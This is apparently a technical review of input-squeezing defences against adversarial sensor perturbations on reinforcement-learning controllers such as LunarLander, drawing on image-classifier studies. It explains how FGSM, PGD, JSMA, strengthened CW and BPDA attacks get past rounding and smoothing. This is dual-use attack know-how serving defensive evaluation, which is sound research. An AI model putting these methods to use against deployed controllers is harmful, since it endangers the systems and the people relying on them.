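# Input-squeezing defences for controllers that read low-dimensional sensor data

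## What input squeezing is and how sensor-driven controllers are attacked

Input squeezing is a family of defences meant to protect a neural network from small malicious changes to its input. A squeezer simplifies the input before the network reads it, mainly by rounding each number to one of a few levels or by smoothing the input, in the hope of removing the malicious change along with the fine detail. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since tried it on controllers that read a short list of physical measurements instead of an image.

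LunarLander, a small simulator in the Gymnasium software library, is a typical test case. A landing craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push, and the controller has to land it on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). Up to a thousand times per attempt, the controller receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for angle and angular velocity, and two that record whether each leg touches the ground. Each time, it chooses one of four actions (do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine). An attacker between the sensors and the controller can alter the eight numbers slightly at every step. For example, the craft may tilt by 0.10 radians while the controller reads 0.05, or drift slowly to the left while the readings show it as stationary. Each error is small, but the controller fires the engines based on these false readings, which can change the craft's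 actual path.

These controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more reward. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the *state*, the actual condition of the environment, from the *observation*, the sensor data, which need not match the state exactly. The *policy* is the trained function, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The *return* is the total reward over one episode, a single attempt from start to finish, and the *clean return* is the return without an attack. In LunarLander, the craft earns reward for getting closer to the pad, slowing down and staying level. It gains 10 points for each leg on the ground and loses 0.3 points for every frame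 with the main engine on. At the end, it gains 100 points for coming to rest or loses 100 for crashing or leaving the screen. An episode with 200 points counts as a solution.

The eight readings form a *sensor vector*, a short observation in which each number has its own physical meaning. The readings differ a good deal in scale, as Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation shows.

| Reading | Range in version 2 | Range in version 3 | Factor to physical units |
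|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −1.5 to 1.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 | 10 |
| Vertical position | −1.5 to 1.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 | 6.666 |
| Horizontal velocity | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | 5 |
| Vertical velocity | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | 7.5 |
| Angle (radians) | −π to π | −2π to 2π | 1 |
| Angular velocity | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | 2.5 |
| Left leg contact | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | none |
| Right leg contact | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | none |

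Version 2 matters here because *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) used it to benchmark attacks and defences. The declared ranges are also wider than the values that occur in flight. An episode ends when the horizontal position reaches 1 in either direction, so a third of the version 2 range for that reading goes unused.

### The threat model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalise the attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the policy a falsified state $\nu(s)$. The policy chooses its action from $\nu(s)$, but the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state $s$. The attacker cannot directly change the controlled system or the reward, so it can do damage only through the policy's actions. The paper gives the example of a car that steers by a slightly wrong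 GPS position and hits a wall it would have avoided with the correct one.

An attacker who could report anything at all would make the problem trivial, so the model confines $\nu(s)$ to a set $B(s)$ of permitted states near the true one. The size of that set is the *attack budget*, written $\varepsilon$. Three measures of size are in common use. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the readings:

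- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. A budget in this measure lets the attacker alter every reading, each by at most $\varepsilon$.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The attacker can spend the whole budget on one reading or spread it thinly.
- $L_0$ is the number of readings that change, regardless of how far.

Shifting only the lander's horizontal position and angle, by 0.05 each, gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.05, an $L_2$ size of about 0.07 and an $L_0$ size of 2.

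An equal $\varepsilon$ on every input is a natural choice for pixels, which all measure brightness on the same scale, but a rather odd one for a sensor vector. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on the raw LunarLander numbers, the attacker can shift the reported horizontal position by half a length unit, the tilt by about three degrees and the angular velocity by 0.125 radians per second, and there is no reason to think these errors are equally serious. The same budget turns a leg contact of 0 into 0.05, a value the real sensor never produces. Rounding that reading back to 0 or 1 would undo the change without altering clean readings, which is the best case for squeezing. Rounding the six continuous readings would alter clean values too.

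### Three attacks

The common attacks in this literature all use the policy network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each reading would alter the output. The attacker therefore needs the network's weights, or a substitute policy that was trained for the same task and shares the target's weaknesses.

The attacker needs a loss to take the gradient of, and a controller has no correct label to compute one from, as an image classifier does. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the trained policy is good at its task, treats its preferred action as the correct label, and searches for inputs that push the policy away from that action. A deep Q-network (DQN) needs an extra step because it estimates the future return of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change in the input usually doesn't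 change that choice, so the gradient is zero. The paper converts the estimates into smooth probabilities to compute the attack and leaves the policy itself unchanged.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Write $o$ for the observation and $L$ for the loss just described:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_o L(\pi, o)\right)$$

Every reading with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by treating the network as if it were linear. For a linear function with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, such a step changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. An Atari-playing network of the kind Huang and colleagues attacked reads four images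 of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, while the lander's policy reads eight. An attack on a sensor vector has few changes to add up, so it has to rely more on the policy responding steeply to individual readings.

**PGD**, projected gradient descent, repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

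$$o^{k+1} = \Pi\left(o^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_o L(\pi, o^k)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Under an $L_\infty$ budget that simply means clipping each reading to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. PGD is normally the stronger attack, because the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide a little further on. Its settings matter, though. Mohan and colleagues use ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. From an unaltered starting point those steps can just reach the edge of the budget, and only for readings where all ten point the same way. If the gradient changes sign along the route, PGD ends up with a smaller change than FGSM would have made.

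**JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes only a few inputs. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute the derivative of every output with respect to every input, rank the inputs by how much they help the attacker, and alter the highest-ranked ones. The original attack continues until the network gives the answer the attacker wants, so its natural measure is $L_0$, the number of inputs changed. The version in the RoAd-RL benchmark picks the two most influential readings, and the library's PyPI page, *RoAd-RL*, also lists an $L_\infty$ limit for it. Two readings are a quarter of the lander controller's input, a much larger share than two pixels are of an image.

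FGSM and PGD also have $L_2$ versions, which Mohan and colleagues use for policies with continuous actions, but $\varepsilon$ does not always mean the same thing in them, so budgets from different papers should be compared with care. Huang and colleagues multiply $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{d}$, for an observation of $d$ numbers, so that the total size of the perturbation matches the $L_\infty$ case. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes a widely used software library, gives a formula without this factor. With eight readings, "$\varepsilon = 0.05$" is a Euclidean length of 0.14 under the first convention and 0.05 under the second.

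### Rounding and smoothing

Bit-depth reduction rounds each input to one of $2^b$ evenly spaced levels. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues multiply by $2^b - 1$, round to the nearest integer and divide again:

$$Q_b(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^b - 1)\,x\right)}{2^b - 1}$$

The distance between neighbouring levels is the *bin width*, $\Delta = 1/(2^b - 1)$. At four bits there are 16 levels and $\Delta$ is 1/15, or about 0.067. Rounding moves a value by at most $\Delta/2$. If the true and falsified readings round to the same level, the policy receives the same input, so the attack on that reading fails.

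Nicolae and colleagues print the formula with rounding down instead of rounding to nearest, so the error can approach a full $\Delta$ and always has the same sign. This slightly darkens a picture, but in a controller it would make every position and velocity reading a little too low.

Sensor readings rarely lie between 0 and 1, so the designer must first rescale them using their declared ranges. A reading with a declared range of $m$ to $M$ has a bin width of $(M - m)/(2^b - 1)$ in its own units. For the lander's horizontal position at four bits, the bin width is 0.2 with the version 2 range and 0.33 with the version 3 range, although the craft flies in the same space in both. How coarsely four-bit squeezing rounds a sensor reading therefore depends on the declared range. This is rarely an issue for images, because the file format fixes a pixel's range.

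Spatial smoothing replaces a value with the mean or median of its neighbours in space. Xu and colleagues slide a small window, such as three by three pixels, across the image and replace the centre pixel with the window's median. This removes a lone altered pixel, because one extreme value has little effect on the median. The method depends on neighbouring pixels measuring the same kind of thing and usually having similar values.

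Neither condition holds for a list of unrelated readings. In LunarLander the angle stands between vertical velocity and angular velocity. Suppose these three read −0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. A three-wide median filter would replace the angle, 0.2, by 0.05, which is the angular velocity, and the controller would take a tilting craft for a nearly upright one. The order of the list is arbitrary too: had the programmers listed the readings differently, the same filter would have produced different nonsense. (A ring of distance sensors around a robot is another matter, since its neighbouring entries really do point at neighbouring places.)

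Temporal smoothing avoids the problem by combining each reading only with its own past. The moving average over the last $w$ steps is

$$\bar{o}_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} o_{t-i}$$

and the median version takes the middle value of the last $w$ readings. Mohan and colleagues average over three steps and take medians over five. The price is delay: when a reading changes steadily, the three-step mean lags one step behind it and the five-step median lags two.

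"Median smoothing" means taking the median of neighbouring pixels in Xu and colleagues' work, but of successive readings in the RoAd-RL benchmark. In that benchmark, "feature squeezing" refers only to rounding, and the smoothers are listed as separate defences, although squeezing in the broad sense includes both.

### What the attacker knows, and what the policy has seen

How much a test of squeezing can prove depends partly on what the attacker knows about the defence. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) call an adversary *static* if it is unaware of any defence and attacks the network with existing methods, and *adaptive* if it knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. Both have full knowledge of the network itself, and He and colleagues call both "white-box". Other papers use "white-box" only for the adaptive attacker and call the static one "gray-box",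 so the label alone doesn't show which test a paper ran.

The RoAd-RL benchmark runs static attacks. Its software gives the attack the current observation, the policy and the budget, but not the defence, and the squeezer then processes the attack's output. An adaptive attacker would also account for the squeezer. Against rounding, it would look for readings close to the boundary between two bins, where a very small push changes the level the policy receives. Against a moving average, it would push in the same direction for several steps in a row so that the pushes don't cancel out in the average.

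Rounding makes adaptive attacks harder because its output is constant within each bin and jumps at the edges. The gradient through the squeezer is therefore zero almost everywhere, and FGSM or PGD applied naively to the squeezed policy has no direction to follow. Attackers can work around this. The toolbox of Nicolae et al. substitutes an approximate gradient for defences that have no usable one, and He et al. ran an ordinary optimiser and checked after each step whether the rounded version of the current input still fooled the network. Testing a squeezer only against static attacks, or only against attacks that stalled on a zero gradient, is therefore not a hard test.

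The other distinction is whether the policy learned from squeezed observations. *Squeezing at deployment only* puts a squeezer in front of a policy that learned from unsqueezed observations. Xu and colleagues did this with image classifiers and counted it as an advantage that the network needs no changes or retraining. Mohan and colleagues do the same with controllers. *Squeezing in training* lets the policy learn from squeezed observations and keeps the same squeezer afterwards. In the toolbox of Nicolae and colleagues, the timing depends on the squeezer. A classifier set up with bit-depth reduction applies it during both training and prediction, but a classifier set up with spatial smoothing applies it only at prediction.

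When squeezing is applied only at deployment, return can fall for two reasons. The rounded readings may lack information that the task requires, or they may contain enough information but in a form that the policy was not trained on. Measuring the clean return with the squeezer on shows the size of the loss but not its cause. Training with the squeezer removes the second cause. It also changes the training data, because a reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting, and with coarse readings it acts differently and visits different states. The first cause remains, because a policy without memory has to respond in the same way to any two situations that round to the same observation, however long it trains.

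## Tests on images and on controllers that see through a camera

Xu and colleagues built their defence on the idea that pictures carry more precision than a classifier needs. A greyscale pixel usually takes one of 256 values and a colour pixel one of about 16 million, yet people easily recognise most black-and-white pictures. The extra precision gives an attacker room to hide changes. Rounding merges many nearly identical pictures into one, so the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to search, and ordinary pictures should lose little.

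How coarse the rounding can be depends on the pictures. The tests used three standard collections: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, in a thousand classes). The digits are nearly black and white already, so rounding to one bit per pixel lowered accuracy on clean digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Photographs look much the same to a person down to about four bits per colour channel and visibly lose detail below that.

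### Results by squeezer and attack

For each collection, Xu and colleagues took 100 pictures that the network classified correctly, attacked them without taking the squeezer into account, and then squeezed the results. Besides FGSM and JSMA, they ran the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and is essentially PGD without a random starting point. They also ran the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_0$ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which uses an optimiser to look for the smallest change that produces a confident error. JSMA and CW were set to produce a particular wrong answer, here the next class in the list. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that the network still classified correctly.

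| Pictures and squeezer | FGSM | BIM | CW $L_\infty$ | CW $L_2$ | CW $L_0$ | JSMA | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 54 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 99.43 |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 92 | 87 | 100 | 83 | 0 | 50 | 99.33 |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 59 | 14 | 43 | 51 | 67 | 82 | 98.95 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 21 | 29 | 69 | 84 | 7 | 23 | 93.11 |
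| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 38 | 56 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 84 | 89.29 |
| ImageNet, none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | not run | 69.70 |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 5 | 4 | 66 | 84 | 38 | not run | 68.00 |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 22 | 28 | 75 | 81 | 85 | not run | 65.40 |

Rounding works best on the digits, against attacks that change many pixels slightly. With one bit the cut-off is 0.5, so a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 rounds to the same value after a shift of 0.3 in either direction, and most pixels of a scanned digit lie in those ranges. Rounding doesn't help on the digits against the $L_0$ version of CW, which changes a few pixels by a lot. The median filter suits this attack because it removes isolated altered pixels. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy against the attack from 0% to 88% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about five and a half points.

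The FGSM and BIM results matter most for controllers, since attacks on controllers are mostly of this kind. On photographs, rounding did poorly against both. Four-bit rounding raised accuracy under FGSM from 15% to 21% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 5% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than the CW attacks. That fits FGSM but not BIM, whose largest change to any pixel on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.008, compared with 0.012 for the CW attack designed to keep that largest change small.

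Another possible reason is that rounding preserves the average change an attack makes to the pixels. FGSM changed ImageNet pixel values by 0.008, while four-bit levels are 0.067 apart. If pixel values are spread evenly between levels, FGSM moves about one in eight across a rounding boundary. Each of those changes by the full 0.067 in the direction the attacker chose, and the rest round to the same level as before. Over the 150,528 values in one of these images, the total change is about as large as it was without rounding. A CW attack is easier to undo because it stops once the wrong answer leads by a set margin, and the random variation that rounding adds can change the answer back.

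### Squeezing as a detector

Xu and colleagues did not recommend a squeezer on its own. Against one-bit rounding, an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain grey, while the network would receive whatever black-and-white picture the attacker had drawn. They used squeezing to detect attacks instead. The network classifies both the original picture $x$ and its squeezed version, and the detector measures how far apart the two lists of class probabilities are:

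$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_i \left| g_i(x) - g_i(\mathrm{squeeze}(x)) \right|$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$. The score runs from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when they put all the probability on different classes. With several squeezers, the detector takes the highest score. The team set the alarm threshold using only clean pictures, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it.

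The best combinations caught 98% of successful static attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The false alarm rate on new clean images was around 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 8.3% on ImageNet. These overall detection rates are averages, and the rates for individual attacks varied widely. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful CW $L_2$ attack but only 21% of the FGSM attacks and 55% of the BIM attacks. On ImageNet, it caught 43% of the FGSM attacks and 64% of the BIM attacks.

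A system with a detector also needs a way to respond to alarms. A website can refuse a picture, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone could return to its base, but a landing craft has to choose an action at every step of its descent. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an attempt of a thousand steps would produce about 50 false alarms. Mohan and colleagues put the squeezer in front of the controller without a detector, although the squeezer's inventors advised against doing so.

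Squeezing combined well with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. On MNIST, a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 classified only 14.84% of digits correctly when the changes reached 0.4. Accuracy was 87.60% with the one-bit filter alone and 94.21% with both defences.

### Attackers who adapt or simply push harder

Those attacks were all static, whereas He and colleagues attacked the squeezers directly. They ran their optimiser from several random starting points and kept the smallest change that still worked after squeezing. Against rounding on MNIST, they succeeded on every digit at every bit depth except two bits, where they succeeded on 99%. One-bit rounding forced them to make larger changes, raising the average $L_2$ size from 1.38 to 3.86, but four-bit rounding left it practically unchanged at 1.39. On CIFAR-10, three-bit rounding raised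 it from 0.214 to 0.945, which He and colleagues still judged imperceptible.

Median smoothing offered no protection. The average change needed for a successful attack was 1.29 on MNIST with a three-by-three window and 0.205 on CIFAR-10 with a two-by-two window, both slightly lower than without a filter. A five-by-five window on MNIST made the attack easier still, lowering the average to 0.61.

Attacks also got past the combined detector on every picture. On MNIST the changes had to be about a quarter larger than for rounding alone. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 0.601, less than the 0.945 for rounding alone. A picture that gets past the detector must produce nearly the same prediction with and without rounding, so it will usually get past plain rounding too. The search against plain rounding had therefore evidently missed some smaller changes, and the fourfold increase overstates the protection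 from rounding.

In reply, Xu and colleagues ran the same adaptive attack on their own MNIST detector, with a better network and a much stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The attack succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong answer would do, and on 24% when the attacker wanted the least likely class. Many of the resulting digits looked obviously wrong. Clipping the changes to 0.3 per pixel cut success to 1%, although an attacker who searched within that limit from the start might do better. Picking the cut-off between black and white at random reduced the 68% success rate to 17%, but optimising the attack against three cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%.

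An attacker doesn't even need to know about the squeezer. In a follow-up note, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, cut the success of targeted CW attacks from nearly 100% to under 6% with a two-by-two median filter. They attributed part of this to the attacks themselves, which change as little as possible and so leave little to undo. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, removed that economy. The CW attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty

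$$f(x, t) = \max\left( \max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa \right)$$

where $Z_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$ and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. The penalty keeps falling until class $t$ leads every other class by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ buys a more secure error at the price of a larger change. The original tests of squeezing had used $\kappa = 10$. On CIFAR-10 with no particular target, the share of attacks that got past the joint detector was 32% at that setting, 78% at 30, 96% at 50 and 100% at 70. On MNIST it went from 0% at 10 to 87% at 40.

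Sharma and Chen also raised the maximum change allowed to iterated FGSM until the attack succeeded on every picture. It needed 0.07 on CIFAR-10, where the photographs still looked normal, and 0.9 on MNIST, which visibly spoils the digit. Rounding to black and white is therefore an obstacle to the attack when the clean data are nearly black and white. Photographs lack the wide gap between pixel values that such data have, and the defence fails at much smaller changes.

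### Why rounding hides the gradient but not the weakness

Many defences of this period looked strong because gradient attacks failed against them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on gradients that an attacker could not use directly. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the attack limits set in the defences' own papers.

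The defended system computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the squeezer and $f$ is the network. The zero gradient that stalls a naive attack comes entirely from $g$, which is flat inside each bin, and $f$ remains as sensitive as it was without the squeezer.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets the useful part back. Rounding changes a value only slightly, so $g(x)$ is close to $x$, and the attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

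$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the input forward through the real squeezer, then computes the gradient as if the squeezer were not there. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.52 and four-bit rounding is applied. The nearest levels are 0.467 and 0.533, with a boundary at 0.5, so the network receives 0.533. If the network's gradient indicates that a darker pixel would help, the attacker lowers the value in steps of 0.005. The first few steps don't change the network's input, so an ordinary gradient attack would never have started. The approximate gradient still points towards a darker pixel, and at 0.495 the pixel rounds to 0.467. A change of 0.025 in the picture has changed the network's input by 0.067. Rounding removes small changes to values in the middle of a bin but magnifies them near its edge.

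Because the gradient is approximate, the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. They reduced accuracy to 0% on ImageNet against input transformations by Guo and colleagues, and to 0% on CIFAR-10 against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that records its rounded brightness. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, lists bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression among the defences that the simple version of BPDA defeats. Adversarial training, which does not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the budget used against thermometer encoding.

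Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has been fooled by hidden gradients:

- a single-step attack does more damage than an iterated one;
- an attack built on a substitute network works better than one on the real network;
- random search finds errors where the gradient attack found none;
- a larger budget does not bring more success, or an unlimited budget still fails to reach 100%.

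All of these apply equally to a squeezed controller, except that the harm is lost return rather than misclassified images. A static attack on a controller avoids the zero gradient because it is computed on the policy without the squeezer. But it doesn't factor in where the bin edges lie, so it wastes much of its budget on changes to readings that rounding then undoes.

### Controllers that act on images

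The most striking success for rounding in control comes from a class project at the University of Memphis. Poudel (2021), in *Latent Representation of Input*, trained a deep Q-network to play the Atari game Pong from stacks of four grey images. Scores run from −21 (losing every round) to +21 (winning every round). Over 20 games, the trained agent averaged +19.75 without an attack, −21 under FGSM, and +21 with four-bit rounding between the attack and the agent. The agent had learned from ordinary 8-bit images, so the squeezing was applied only at deployment.

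The attack was extremely small, however, with a budget of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so the image file could not store the change. The gap between four-bit levels is 22 times the attack's budget. Pong also consists of a few flat shades. If none of them lies within 0.003 of a rounding boundary, rounding removes the attack completely and the agent plays as it would without it. An ImageNet photograph has a wide spread of values, so some pixels always lie near a boundary.

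Poudel tested only one attack budget, against an attacker who did not know about the rounding. Poudel did not run the agent with rounding and no attack, so the rise from +19.75 to +21 can't be attributed to rounding. The experiment does show that a Pong agent can play perfectly from 16 shades of grey without retraining. It is still unknown how large an attack the defence can withstand. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives 8/255 to 16/255 as the usual budgets for tests on AI agents that read images, which are ten to twenty times larger than Poudel's.

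*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a much bigger test. It attacks agents that learn a *world model*, an internal model of how a scene develops. Such an agent compresses each camera image into an internal state, carries that state from step to step, and learns its behaviour partly from sequences it generates with that model. The benchmark covers four versions of one such agent, Dreamer, on ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld collection and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking, reaching and balancing. The attacks use FGSM or ten steps of PGD and target the agent's actions, its estimate of future reward or its internal state.

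Attacks sharply reduced the scores of agents without a defence. Zhang and colleagues average each agent's score over a range of attack budgets and express it as a fraction of the maximum. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.82 on the Control Suite under random noise, but 0.35 to 0.42 under the five kinds of deliberate attack. On the robot-arm tasks, it scored 0.87 under noise and 0.47 to 0.65 under attack.

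The team then put three kinds of preprocessing in front of the agents, on eight of the tasks: JPEG compression, a median filter and added random noise. They did not test bit-depth reduction. JPEG is a relative of it, because it rounds the strengths of visual patterns within small blocks of the image and rounds the finest patterns most coarsely. They measured the benefit as

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

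where each $R$ is a return. A value of 1 means that the defence restored the clean return, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative value means that it made things worse.

JPEG and the median filter recovered the most performance under static attacks, though only part of what was lost. Their benefit also fell the most under adaptive attacks, which used BPDA-style gradients through the preprocessing, because an attacker can model a fixed transformation accurately. The benefit of added noise fell less, but only because it was so small to begin with, and its recovery was sometimes negative. In the benchmark's overall ranking, the agent Dreamer-Pro had negative recovery from preprocessing, meaning the defences made its performance worse overall.

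*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* includes one of the few recent tests of plain bit-depth reduction. Three-bit rounding lowered the agents' accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points. Under an attack designed to survive rounding, rescaling and small noise, accuracy was at or below 40.0% with rounding and with comparably mild JPEG compression or noise, while a different purification method kept it at 85.0%. Harsher JPEG compression did better, with 60.1% at quality 30 and 76.7% at quality 10, because the attacker had not prepared for compression that strong. An attacker who learns of the new setting can prepare for it, however. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), Shin and Song got past JPEG in a similar way, by making it differentiable.

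### Sliding a plate and balancing a pole

Recovery varied widely between tasks in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. Of the eight tasks with preprocessing, recovery was greatest on Plate Slide Back, in which a robot arm slides a plate to a goal, and smallest on Cartpole Balance, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires from the image. The plate, the table and the goal are large shapes that stay recognisable after compression or smoothing, and several of them provide the same information. The arm can also slide a plate with only a rough estimate of where things are. The balancing agent has to read the angle of a thin pole, and the filter that removes the attack also blurs the pole. A small error in the angle leads to a wrong push, the pole tips further, and the agent has little time to correct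 it.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of the two extreme tasks, and no experiment in the benchmark separates the effect of blurring from that of the task's low tolerance for error. One could thicken the pole in the image and see whether the median filter then helps. If it did, blurring would be the cause; otherwise the cause would be the low tolerance for error, which would be more worrying for controllers that read sensors.

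In the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks on only some of the images, using four Control Suite tasks. R2-Dreamer's average score across random noise and the five deliberate attacks was 0.58 when they altered every image, 0.77 when they altered every second one, and 0.94 when they altered every fourth. The agent's internal state recovers if enough clean images arrive in between. A squeezer might therefore be useful even if it stops the attack at most steps but not all. Early errors do more lasting damage, though. The score was 0.75 when they altered only the first half of an episode and 0.81 when they altered only the second half.

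### From pixels to sensor readings

The lesson about adaptive attacks also applies to sensor vectors, because it does not depend on the input being an image. BPDA works on any squeezer whose output stays close to its input. With a short vector, the attacker may not even need a gradient. If the budget for each reading is less than half a bin width, each of the lander's six continuous readings can be rounded to at most two levels, and rounding restores the two leg contacts. The policy can then receive at most 64 different inputs, and an attacker with a copy of the policy can try them all, which would be infeasible with the 28,224 numbers that a Pong agent receives.

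The good results on clean images carry over much less well to sensor data. In an image of the lander, its tilt would show in the position of hundreds of edge pixels, and rounding each of them to 16 shades would barely move the edge. In the sensor vector, the tilt is a single number. Four-bit rounding over the range that LunarLander declares in version 2 puts neighbouring tilt values 24 degrees apart, and the exact tilt cannot be recovered from the other readings in the same observation. A classifier also needs only one answer for a whole range of images, such as a 7 in greyscale and the same 7 in black and white, while a controller often needs a different action for a slightly different angle.

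The tests on images also do not settle what smoothing does to sensor readings. The median filters in these experiments compare neighbouring pixels within one image, so they add no delay, while a filter over successive readings does. A controller that receives the pole's angle directly as a number also avoids the problem of the blurred pole in Cartpole Balance, but it still has to balance the pole with whatever error the squeezer adds to the angle. Some robots use both kinds of input, and accurate sensor readings do not necessarily protect them from a manipulated image. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked controllers that read the robot's joint positions as well as camera images. They placed a small patch, about 2% of the image, in the wrist camera's view and left the joint readings untouched. The patch made the controller $\pi_0$ fail on 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do.

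## Mathematical analysis of rounding a short vector

Rounding replaces a reading $x$ with the nearest level $Q(x)$, at most half a bin width, $\Delta/2$, away. If the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in its bin, the error $Q(x) - x$ averages zero and its mean square is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\, de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

The typical error, in the root-mean-square sense, is therefore $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$, or about $0.29\,\Delta$.

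If an attacker can move the reading by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the falsified values fill an interval of length $2\varepsilon$. Rounding hides all of them only if that interval fits inside one bin. The bin width $\Delta$ must therefore be at least $2\varepsilon$, so the largest rounding error, $\Delta/2$, is at least as large as the largest change the attacker can make.

Even a bin width of $\Delta = 2\varepsilon$ protects only a reading in the exact middle of its bin. A reading is safe if it lies more than $\varepsilon$ from both edges, which holds for a fraction $1 - 2\varepsilon/\Delta$ of values. To keep a single reading safe 90% of the time, the bins must be $20\varepsilon$ wide. The typical rounding error is then $5.8\varepsilon$, and it affects the controller's input at every step, even when there is no attack.

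### Errors with and without retraining

How much these errors matter depends on the data the policy was trained on. The running example uses eight readings scaled to $[-1, 1]$ and rounded to four bits, so $\Delta = 2/15 \approx 0.133$. The bit depth, the number of readings and the budgets below come from the LunarLander tests by Mohan and colleagues, although the lander's own readings do not all range from $-1$ to $1$.

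With squeezing at deployment only, the policy expects $x$ and receives $Q(x + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the attacker's change. The two can differ by $\varepsilon + \Delta/2$, compared with $\varepsilon$ if there were no defence. The average case is worse than without a defence too. Shifting an evenly spread reading by $\delta$ leaves it evenly spread, so the rounding error is on average unrelated to the attack, and the mean squares simply add:

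$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(x+\delta) - x)^2\right] = \delta^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

No choice of $\Delta$ makes this smaller than $\delta^2$. If the attack is static and the readings are evenly spread, rounding the input to an already trained policy always increases the mean-square error of that input.

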